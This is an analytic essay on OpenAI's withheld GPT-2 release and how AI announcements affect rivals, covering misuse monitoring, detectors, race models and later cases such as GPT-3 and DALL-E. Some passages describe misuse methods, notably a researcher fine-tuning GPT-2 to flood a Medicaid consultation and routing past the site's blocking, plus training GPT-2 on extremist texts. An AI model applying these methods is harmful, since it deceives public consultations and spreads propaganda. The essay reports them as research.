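Anyone rebuilding GPT-2 needed its design, the skill to train it, and enough text and computing power. OpenAI had published the design. Collecting the text took work but little money, and became unnecessary once Gokaslan and Cohen released their dataset, OpenWebText. Researchers still rely on it. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025), a blog post about rebuilding the smallest model, lists it as one of the two main open datasets for the purpose.

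Computing was by far the largest expense, and the only thing the students could not have supplied themselves. At cloud prices it cost between about $25,000 and $50,000, which is trivial for a company but more than most individuals can afford. This probably kept more people from trying than any other barrier, but Google could remove it by providing the computing power. Leahy, the Brown students, Zellers's group and Salesforce all trained on Google's machines, and Google gave Leahy enough computing power for a GPT-2 without formally checking his qualifications. Once OpenAI had published its paper, Google had more say than OpenAI over which students could rebuild the model.

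Leahy's scores show that computing power alone was not enough. Both student projects had inexperienced members, the same paper and free access to Google's hardware. The clearest difference is that Gokaslan and Cohen could start from working code and settings for a model of this design and size. The comparison is imperfect, since they also worked as a pair, had two academic colleagues and had more time. Still, it suggests that withholding the training code made GPT-2 harder to rebuild until another group published equivalent code for its own model, Grover.

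By November, OpenAI accepted that secrecy no longer worked. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that because the company had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, withholding the largest one could not stop motivated people from replicating the results.

Hobbyists now train models in the GPT-2 style. Gwern's *‘GPT-2’ directory*, a collection of links about the model, lists a 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, titled "Introducing Nanochat: The Best ChatGPT That $100 Can Buy". His $100 is the price of a small chatbot, not a copy of the largest GPT-2, but it is one five-hundredth of what the Brown students' computing was worth. Matching the original in every respect can still be difficult. Thomas (2026) reported in July, in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, that his own GPT-2-style models followed instructions less well than OpenAI's seven-year-old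 ones. He was still running experiments to find out why.

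## Did withholding GPT-2 reduce misuse?

Withholding GPT-2 for nine months could prevent misuse only if somebody would have misused the model during that time and had no other way to do it. The argument over GPT-2 led Shevlane and Dafoe to work out when publishing AI research helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Their framework considers only security and not the ordinary benefits of open science, so a developer may still have good reasons to publish a model even if doing so would make misuse worse.

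### Who stood to gain from the weights?

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could put it to use. They then ask how many people will work on a defence once they know of the danger, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the Goldilocks zone. The range depends on what researchers publish. Ready-made code for breaking into a program takes almost no skill to run, so the zone includes beginners. It can also include very strong laboratories if the publication contains an insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had.

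The people who stood to gain from the weights of the larger GPT-2 models were those who could run a downloaded model, and perhaps train it further, but lacked the skill or money to train their own. A state agency with its own AI researchers could train a similar model itself, while someone who could not program would have been unable to use the weights, at least until others built easier tools.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that withholding a model isn't pointless just because a capable government could rebuild it, since that reasoning considers only the strongest attackers. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and argue that a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to publish, but it doesn't help measure what a past decision achieved. Any estimate of what withholding GPT-2 achieved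 has to account for the copy that the Brown students released in August 2019.

Defending against machine-written text is hard because the weakness is in people's habits. Shevlane and Dafoe compare the problem with a fraud in which criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice and don't want to give that up. Readers likewise tend to assume that a person wrote a fluent, relevant paragraph. This habit can't be patched like a software flaw, which a company can often repair in weeks. Warning the public can also do harm, since people who learn to distrust what they read may also distrust true reports.

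Large platforms are better placed to defend against misuse because they can protect all their users at once. But a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers, who could probably have found the relevant ideas without OpenAI's help. The framework therefore somewhat favours withholding the weights, which would have helped some attackers a lot and the best-equipped defenders only a little. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively reach a similar view of AI research in general, expecting publication to worsen security in a significant fraction of cases.

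This reasoning shows who could have gained from having the weights, but not whether any of them wanted to write spam with GPT-2 in 2019.

### What OpenAI saw on the forums

To find out whether withholding GPT-2 reduced misuse, OpenAI staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and spoke to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divide possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources.

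| Who | Could they get a comparable model without OpenAI? | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| People with little skill or money, some of them merely curious | Not before August 2019 | Talk of misuse, with little technical understanding |
| Programmers able to build a product, such as a spam tool | Only with computing worth tens of thousands of dollars | GPT-2 bots for the discussion sites Reddit and Discord, but no finished malicious product |
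| State-backed and other highly skilled groups | Probably, within months | Very little, though it knew that several governments had experimented with language models |

OpenAI found a few explicit plans for misuse on the public forums, but no large-scale misuse and nobody sharing clearly malicious code. Later discussions turned to spam and phishing, where a sender needs many messages and expects few replies, but OpenAI saw no one writing software for either.

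The talk of misuse had already declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that media attention after the February announcement had caused the talk in the first place. If so, the announcement worked against the withholding by alerting people to a new kind of misuse they might not otherwise have thought of. Little seems to have come of this because those people did not know how to use the model, but another announcement might reach people who do.

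By November, OpenAI thought that less skilled misusers were a less immediate threat than it had feared. It was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 without a person checking them. OpenAI's remaining worry was that somebody would build a simple public service for producing text in bulk. It had already seen an app let unskilled people make fake videos, and a program called LOIC let them join attacks that overwhelm websites with traffic.

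Forum monitoring is good at finding people who want help or an audience. A spammer with a working system wants neither, and has commercial reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI said that tracking state-backed groups required specialists and that it could not devote significant resources to the work. Its staff also mostly looked for people discussing GPT-2, rather than for text GPT-2 had generated. OpenAI could reasonably report that it had found little misuse, but it could not tell how much it had missed.

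### Would people believe it?

OpenAI's partners spent part of the delay testing how harmful the larger models might be. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and her colleague Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They kept the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible around 75% of the time, much the same as the real article.

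Someone flooding a website with stories cannot pick the best ones by hand, as a patient propagandist could. In a second study, dated October 2019, Kreps and McCain therefore used 300 stories from each model and had a program remove stray text such as advertisements. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The ratings, combined into a score out of 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest.

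When OpenAI published the largest model, it cited a gap in credibility between that model and the second largest, but the gap was small enough to be chance. The same scores suggest that most of the added credibility came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released two months before the date of the study. Kreps and McCain also left out the smallest model, so their survey cannot show how much added credibility OpenAI was withholding between February and May.

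One reader noted in a comment that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others spotted mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. Some suspected "fake news", but no reader indicated that they thought a machine had written the story.

In a later paper, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) added an experiment on immigration, a subject on which Americans already had strong views. They prompted GPT-2 with stories from the left-leaning *Huffington Post*, the right-leaning Fox News and the Associated Press, and showed people the original, GPT-2's version, or GPT-2's version with a warning that a machine had written it. People tended to believe whichever story suited their politics, but Kreps and colleagues reported that no set of stories changed attitudes towards immigration.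 They disclosed that Brundage worked for OpenAI and that the company had provided early access to the model.

This makes GPT-2 look less dangerous as a tool of persuasion, at least when people read one article on a familiar subject. But propagandists sometimes aren't trying to change opinions. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* notes that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench people's existing attitudes. Others might produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. A survey that measures changes of opinion would miss both effects.

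### Training GPT-2 on extremist writing

The Middlebury Institute's researchers thought that extremists might care less about fake news than about filling online discussions with their own views. They trained four versions of GPT-2, each on a different set of texts: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works, and anarchist books and magazines. They then had each version complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and fed the last sentence of its output back to it several times to get a longer passage.

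The researchers had no direct way to score ideology, so they compared the vocabulary of the outputs and checked whether software could sort them into groups by topic. The four versions mostly used the language of their sources, and their outputs fell into fairly clear groups. But the white supremacist version produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had listed arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them, and the anarchist sample the researchers printed reads like a newspaper column about income inequality.

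The experiment showed that a group with a modest collection of texts could make GPT-2 imitate its propaganda, but it didn't test whether the imitations would recruit anyone. Extremists could have tried the method before November, because anyone could download and retrain the smallest model from February and the next larger one from May.

### How long did the defences last?

In May 2019, OpenAI published samples of text from all four models, along with a simple detector based on the words and word pairs in a passage. OpenAI tested it on an even mix of human and machine-written passages, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model's text and 74% for the largest's. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely candidates for each word, which makes text more predictable. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further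 on Amazon reviews, accuracy dropped to 76%.

The detector that OpenAI released in November was right about 95% of the time on the largest model's text, which OpenAI judged too low to rely on alone. For example, suppose a detector is wrong about 5% of human passages and 5% of machine-written ones, and a website receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them machine-written. The detector would catch 95 of those 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human comments, so about five out of every six accusations would be false.

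A detector can help investigators even if it misses most machine-written text. When the Middlebury group tried Grover's detector on the extremist versions of GPT-2, it missed most of their output but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of what a network of accounts posts, an expert has grounds to look more closely. Platforms can also check evidence that doesn't depend on the wording, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. OpenAI expected this kind of evidence to remain central however good the text became.

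One result suggests that developers who withhold a model should still give defenders some of its output. Detectors trained on text from the largest GPT-2 also worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on a small version's text did worse on the largest version's. A researcher with only the public model would therefore have built a weaker detector. The samples OpenAI released in May partly solved this problem by letting researchers study the large models' writing without the weights.

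It is less clear that the detection research needed nine months of withholding. Facebook's researchers reached 93.8% accuracy in one test using their own model, and Zellers's group reported 92% for Grover on text from Grover models. Public detectors also help forgers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that once Grover's detector had filtered out the text it could recognise, the remaining text was harder to catch. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its own detector would help people evade it.

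Better text generators soon made this detection work outdated. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a detector for text from many companies' models. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. Among the same 10,000 comments, those rates would produce 26 correct accusations and 891 false ones. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023, less than six months after launching it, because of its low accuracy. The 2019 and 2023 figures come from different tests, so they do not measure the decline exactly. But OpenAI said the new detector was significantly more reliable than its predecessor on text from recent systems, which suggests that the GPT-2 detector had become much less useful as generators improved.

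### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

While OpenAI was preparing the final release, Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, used GPT-2 to flood a US government website with comments. He had been studying how advocacy groups influence policy. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he wanted to show federal agencies how easily someone could manipulate their public consultations.

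*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss targeted a consultation on Idaho's proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He downloaded 18,896 comments on similar proposals in 17 states and changed the local details, for instance by replacing the names of major cities with Boise. He then trained GPT-2 on the edited comments, using code that another programmer had published for free. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001.

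Weiss's program submitted the comments from an old laptop over about four days in late October 2019. The website began blocking the program's connections after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. GPT-2 wrote 55.3% of the 1,810 comments on the proposal. Some of its comments described invented experiences, such as having a daughter with high blood pressure. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

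He also tested whether people could recognise them. After a screening test that removed careless or confused participants, 108 people judged a selection of short comments from the consultation. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public in February, so his experiment is not evidence of what people did with the withheld models. If anything, it shows that one kind of misuse did not require them. Comments of 75 to 100 words leave little room for contradictions, and the model had learned the subject from thousands of real examples. A person still had to discard half the output, but reading 2,000 short comments is much less work than writing 1,000.

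The timing also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring could miss misuse. Weiss's program submitted its last comment on 30 October, and six days later OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Weiss was a researcher with an ethics adviser, so this was not a malicious attack that OpenAI missed. But a lobbyist could have submitted comments the same way without mentioning it on a forum, and would not have admitted it afterwards.

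The agency that runs Medicaid said it had added safeguards to its comment system in response to Weiss's experiment, which used a model that anyone could download. The agency declined to describe the safeguards (Wisconsin Watch, 2023). Weiss had recommended tests that ask visitors to prove they are human. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this was an unusually favourable case for defenders, because one agency could change one website without having to teach millions of readers to be suspicious.

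### Why did so little misuse come to light?

OpenAI's delay may have reduced misuse, but only if some people were ready to misuse the larger models, could not manage with a smaller one, and could not build their own. The amateurs on the forums do not fit this description well, because they had access to a weaker model from February and showed no sign of being able to use it.

The best test would be whether misuse rose once the full model was public. OpenAI published its final report on the day of that release, so its monitoring results don't cover the period after it. Stronger models then made the comparison harder. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected outside users in 2020. Schneier (2021) warned in *Grassroots Bot Campaigns Are Coming* that it would make large numbers of varied, convincing public comments trivially easy to produce. CSET's *AI can write disinformation now and dupe human readers*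 reports that Georgetown University researchers used it to draft false stories and social media posts. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, and people could download much larger models. Someone planning to mass-produce text by then had little reason to choose GPT-2, so its absence from later campaigns would not show whether the delay had reduced misuse.

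GPT-2 may instead have been too weak to matter. Many academic AI researchers said at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). A person had to check the model's output, and misusers already had simpler methods. The US communications regulator received 22 million comments when it consulted the public on internet rules in 2017. Weiss cites an estimate that about 96% came from software that swapped words in and out of set sentences. GPT-2 would have avoided the repeated patterns by which analysts later recognised those comments, but the senders managed to submit millions without it.

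The Idaho comments show the limits of this explanation. Even the smallest GPT-2 could write good enough short texts on a narrow subject when somebody was willing to sort them. It was much less suited to running unattended, as a spammer would want.

Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes that well-founded predictions of harm do eventually come true. But he thought that he and others had a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Timing matters when deciding whether to withhold a model, because a nine-month delay helps only if the danger arrives within those nine months or people use the time to build lasting defences.

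People may also have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing. Victims could hardly have reported it if they didn't realise a machine had written the text. Kreps and McCain's readers didn't suspect a machine even when they distrusted the story, and Weiss's readers couldn't identify machine-written comments when he asked them to. Governments had the strongest reasons for secrecy and the most resources. But a capable government could probably have trained its own model, so any misuse by one would be only weak support for the delay.

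The strongest case for the delay concerns programmers who sell tools to spammers. They could run a downloaded model but might not have risked $25,000 on training one, and they had no reason to discuss their business in public. OpenAI thought it would take time for anyone to turn GPT-2 into a finished malicious product. OpenAI could not know how many people would have started building one in February if the weights had been available.

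## How does an announcement change what rivals do?

Rivals can react to an announcement without having the model's weights. A company that hears of a competitor's success may start its own project or decide that it is too late to compete.

### What rivals learn

A rival can learn from an announcement at least that the goal is reachable (the feasibility signal). It may also learn roughly what the project costs, which method works, and that a competitor is ahead. Withholding only the weights hides none of this. For example, OpenAI published GPT-2's design and size, so anyone who knew the price of computing could estimate the budget.

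The rival still has to find out for itself what can go wrong. Leahy's weak copy of GPT-2 showed that a few unpublished settings can matter a great deal, and failed attempts cost money. Ben Cottier, who carried out the Rethink Priorities study of how models like GPT-3 spread, estimates that GPT-3's final training run used $12 million of computing, and that experiments and false starts brought the total to $49 million. By these estimates, which have wide ranges, a rival that budgeted for a single successful run would have had about a quarter of what OpenAI needed.

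Rivals learn much more from some announcements than from others. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. In January 2021 it announced DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions. In July 2025 it announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Announcement | Evidence that the goal was reachable | Cost | Method | Who was ahead |
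|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Test scores, then hosted use by outsiders | Rivals could estimate it from the published size and computing | Described in a paper, without the training software | OpenAI, with a model about ten times larger than earlier ones of its kind |
| DALL-E | Selected pictures | Rivals could estimate it from the model's 12 billion parameters | Outlined at once, described in a paper the next month | OpenAI |
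| Olympiad model | A score and the model's written proofs | Not disclosed | Only hints | OpenAI, until Google announced the same score two days later |

### When is it worth starting?

Suppose a rival starts a project only if

*p × V > c*

where p is its estimate of the chance that the project will succeed, V is the value of the prize and c is the cost, which it pays whether or not it succeeds. Let the prize be worth 100 and the cost be 40. A rival that gives itself a 30% chance expects to win 30, so it stays out. Then a competitor announces that it has succeeded.

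| What the rival believes | p | V | p × V | Does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has done it | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | No |
| It works, and coming second is still worth 60 | 0.95 | 60 | 57 | Yes |
| It works, but coming second is worth only 40 | 0.95 | 40 | 38 | No |
| It may work, and coming second is worth 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | No |

The same announcement can therefore encourage a rival or deter it. With p at 0.95, the rival breaks even when the prize is worth about 42, so it stays out only if being second destroys more than about 58% of the value. The rival in the last row only half believes the announcement, so it fears coming second but isn't confident enough to try.

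The estimate p combines two doubts, whether the goal is reachable at all and whether this particular rival could reach it. The announcement removes only the first, so it mostly influences rivals that already have the means. Suppose a large company thinks there is a 32% chance that the goal is reachable, and a 95% chance that it would get there if so. Multiplying these gives a p of about 0.3, which the announcement raises to 0.95. A student group with the same first doubt might have only a 10% chance even at a reachable goal, because it cannot pay for the computing. Its p rises from about 0.03 to 0.1, which still gives it no reason to start.

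Rivals may also revise their estimate of the cost, c. If the announcement lowers it from 40 to 25, the project becomes worth starting even at the old p of 0.3. Costs also fall as other people publish tools and buy better machines. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million in total on computing for OPT-175B, its 2022 copy of GPT-3, compared with OpenAI's $49 million for the original.

Withholding a model preserves some of the reward for replicating it. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, nobody who merely wanted a free GPT-3 would have needed to build one. By announcing the model while withholding it, OpenAI raised everyone's estimate of the odds that such a project would succeed, but left other groups able to publish the first open version.

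### Encouragement and discouragement in research races

Choi's 1991 economics paper, *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, considers a race between firms that don't know how hard a discovery is, and so don't know their chance of making it in a given period (the hazard rate). When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning falls because it is behind, but the firm also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. Choi says that earlier theories left out this encouraging effect, and that either effect can be larger.

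A simple calculation, which is not Choi's, shows how strong the encouragement can be. A firm thinks a project is equally likely to be easy, with a 50% chance of success each year and an average wait of two years, or hard, with a 10% chance and an average wait of ten. It expects to wait six years. Then a rival succeeds in its first year of trying. That result is five times as likely if the project is easy, so the firm now puts the chance that it is easy at five in six, and its expected wait drops to three years and four months.

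If the rival had instead tried for a year and failed, the firm's expected wait would have risen to a little over seven years. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that as time passes without success, firms grow pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. If a developer succeeds and keeps quiet, its rivals may therefore grow steadily more doubtful, so an announcement can do more than bring forward a decision they were about to make.

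Choi suggests his theory may also explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. If success would encourage competitors, a firm has a selfish reason to hide it. Some AI developers have delayed announcements, apparently with mixed motives. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher, a larger language model, nine months sooner. He thinks both companies wanted, among other things, to delay wide access to a powerful model.

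Firms that learn they are behind may keep competing. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops the usual assumption that a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chances, and finds that the firm that is behind works to catch up under some conditions. It would be useful to know which of these conditions hold in AI, where a company that loses one race keeps its staff, data and machines for the next.

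### Does knowing more about rivals make a race more dangerous?

Rivals that hurry may also take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also have a level of enmity. At 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't mind who wins.

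Armstrong and colleagues then compare what happens when the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge gains little, on average, from cutting safety, whereas one that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to do it. In the second row, where teams dislike each other less and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, it is safer for them to know everything than to know only their own position.

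This supports secrecy less than it might seem to. Every team in the model is already racing, so it leaves out rivals that join because of an announcement. It also compares cases where all teams' capabilities are public or none are, while a real announcement usually reveals one team's. And companies know a great deal about their own abilities, so the safest column, which assumes they don't, probably doesn't apply to them.

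Bostrom applied similar reasoning to openness in AI. A team that has built a very advanced system might need six more months to make it controllable. In a close race, taking that time could let a less careful team take the lead. He was fairly confident that publishing science and code would make the race closer, but wrote only that openness about capability "possibly" would. His claim about capability relied on an earlier model he had built with Armstrong and Shulman, so it isn't independent support for that model.

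Later theorists changed the assumptions and got different answers. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object that in the earlier model the best performer always wins. They add luck. If two states' performance differs by some amount d, the leader wins with probability

*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × d))*

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and relax, while others find that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

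The history of the atomic bomb counts against secrecy. American physicists hurried to build it partly because they did not know how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Two papers from 2026 examine whether companies could instead tacitly agree to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that each keep developing until they choose to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. But faster detection does not always help, because when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster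 detection means they lose less by waiting.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or slow down AI development while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. Both can keep to that pace if each expects the other to start racing on discovering a breach. A firm that can hide its latest models can cheat for longer before its rival responds. If safety advances at half a firm's top speed and the firm can hide its work for six months, it can build a lead worth three months of development at top speed before its rival notices. When the risk is low enough, the firms race however long the hiding period is. At intermediate levels of risk, they can hold back only if that period is short enough, and when the risk is high enough, they can hold back whatever its length.

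On this account, a developer that announces an unreleased model may make the race less intense, because its rivals no longer have to guess what it has. But the theory requires regular disclosure. A company that chooses which results to announce, and when, gives its rivals no reason to treat its silence as a sign of restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside companies could provide information more steadily.

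A little experimental evidence fits the worry that an announcement makes companies that are behind careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and responded to their opponent's last move. Unlike companies, the players had no lawyers or shareholders, so companies may behave differently.

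Which theory applies depends largely on how much of the reward goes to the winner. If being second is nearly worthless, the pessimistic results look right. But being second seems to have been worth something in language models so far, since many companies built something like GPT-3 after OpenAI did and thought it worth the money.

### GPT-3 and the companies that followed

OpenAI tried to announce GPT-3 quietly, with a deliberately dull paper and without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. One senior employee told Shevlane that holding the paper back had been nerve-racking, because another group might publish first. For six weeks after the paper appeared, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of the hosted model posted demonstrations on Twitter, especially of GPT-3 writing software.

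Public excitement came mainly from people using the model, but AI researchers could learn a lot from the paper alone. It showed that making a language model much larger, with little change in design, produced much better results. Some researchers thought this made the paper riskier than the model.

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between one and 18 months. He first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than people would have expected. Extending the trend in computing used for training gave 25 months, adjusting for the most ambitious projects always running ahead of that trend gave two, and one researcher's offhand remark gave 12. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%, for an average of about 11 months, then lowered the figure after considering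 what other people in the field had told him.

The average of 25, two and 12 is a rough estimate, and someone who trusted the trend more than Cottier did could easily double it. He also could not tell whether rivals had reacted to the paper, to inside knowledge or to the July excitement. The testimony is more useful. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said DeepMind's staff had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model first, but she was unsure whether it would have made this a priority.

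Both accounts describe organisations that could do the work but had not fully committed to it. Evidence that the work is feasible should affect such rivals most. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and kept it secret for another year. The first comparable model made public, HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver, appeared a year after GPT-3, and several more soon followed. Cottier thinks a year is more than enough time to build one, which suggests most of these projects began after OpenAI's paper.

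The companies mostly avoided copying GPT-3. Gopher was larger, HyperCLOVA was built for Korean, and DeepMind's Chinchilla used computing power more efficiently. Cottier thinks developers did this partly because a new result attracts more attention than a repeated one. In terms of the worked example, they avoided the penalty for coming second by building something slightly different. This may be one reason AI announcements seem to deter so few competitors.

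OpenAI's publicity probably sped up its competitors by months, but they did not quickly release their weights to the public. Cottier counts nine GPT-3-like models before May 2022, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. People who needed to run a model of this class on their own machines had to wait until Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

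### The people who wanted an open GPT-3

Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, helped start the first open attempt to copy GPT-3. In early July 2020 he suggested in an online chat group that its members compete with OpenAI, and another member, Leo Gao, replied that he seriously wanted to. The group became EleutherAI. This was before the burst of GPT-3 demonstrations later that month, so the quiet announcement had been enough to prompt them to try.

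Leahy explained EleutherAI's reasons in 2021. He argued that well-funded organisations could already build such models, and that AI safety researchers needed one they could examine. He had once held back a model to set an example, but by then he thought that withholding models mostly kept them from the people who would study them.

EleutherAI did not match GPT-3. Google's free computing programme, which had been enough for a model like GPT-2, was too small. The cloud company CoreWeave then lent the group processors as a test of its new hardware, but shortages and CoreWeave's budget limited the number. In February 2022 EleutherAI published a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Sid Black, one of its main developers, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the group had enough skill to build the full-sized model. Cottier suspected this was too optimistic.

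The student group in the worked example also had plenty of motivation but too little computing power. Although EleutherAI failed, it had published a large collection of training text called the Pile, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. Meta also used software that NVIDIA had published for training large models. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which each group publishes a dataset, tool or smaller model that makes the next group's work easier. An announcement can start a cascade even when the first groups to respond cannot reproduce the model.

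Meta's researchers wrote that models like GPT-3 were hard to study because outsiders could use them only through an API, if at all, and that Meta wanted to give researchers the weights. If OpenAI had shared GPT-3 with more researchers, Meta would have lost much of its stated reason for copying it. Wider access to GPT-2 might similarly have satisfied Zellers's group.

### DALL-E and Stable Diffusion

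OpenAI announced DALL-E on 5 January 2021 with a web page of pictures, including avocado-shaped armchairs. It never published the full model. More than 19 months later, on 22 August 2022, Stability AI officially released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which made better pictures than DALL-E.

One of Stable Diffusion's two main components, its training data, has a clear connection to the announcement of DALL-E. Training such a system takes an enormous number of captioned pictures, and in early 2021 no public collection was large enough. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, helped found LAION, a volunteer group that set out to build one. He told Bloomberg in 2023 that DALL-E had inspired him but had also made him worry about a few companies controlling the technology. LAION published its first dataset, with 400 million captioned pictures, in 2021. Its description of the dataset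 lists DALL-E among the systems that outsiders could not train for lack of data. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a later, larger LAION dataset.

The German university researchers behind Stable Diffusion published an important forerunner of its method in December 2020, about three weeks before anyone outside OpenAI saw DALL-E's pictures. It was a way of compressing pictures so that a model could learn to generate them with less computation. The researchers would very probably have gone on to build a better image generator without DALL-E's announcement, although it might have been smaller and would certainly have used different data.

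OpenAI also helped rivals more directly. On the day it announced DALL-E, it published a smaller version of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. LAION used CLIP to discard pictures with badly matched captions, and Stable Diffusion used part of a later version to interpret users' requests. The news that DALL-E worked therefore doesn't explain everything that followed.

### The mathematics olympiad

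OpenAI's announcement of 19 July 2025 is closer to a pure feasibility signal. Its experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42. OpenAI published the proofs but no paper, and said it did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. It presented the model as unfinished research and did not cite misuse as a reason for withholding it.

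Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for a model whose answers the olympiad's own graders had marked. That was too little time to have built the model in response. On 27 November the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six problems. It was the first open-weight model reported to reach gold-medal standard on that year's problems, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement.

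DeepSeek had been working on mathematics for well over a year before this apparently fast response. It had published a model for mathematics in February 2024 and several programs for writing formal proofs after that. In July 2024 Google DeepMind had announced a system that came within one point of a gold medal, so by the following summer few specialists can have thought the goal was out of reach. A trading firm, XTX Markets, had also offered $5 million in 2023 for the first publicly shared AI to win gold in an approved contest.

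The one piece of news in the announcement was OpenAI's statement that its model was a general-purpose system that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Google's 2024 system and DeepSeek's earlier provers had depended on a formal language that software can check, but DeepSeekMath-V2 did not. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI, but Google had made the same change by July, and DeepSeek gave its own technical reason. It wrote that rewarding a model for correct final answers does not ensure sound reasoning, so it had trained a second model to check the reasoning.

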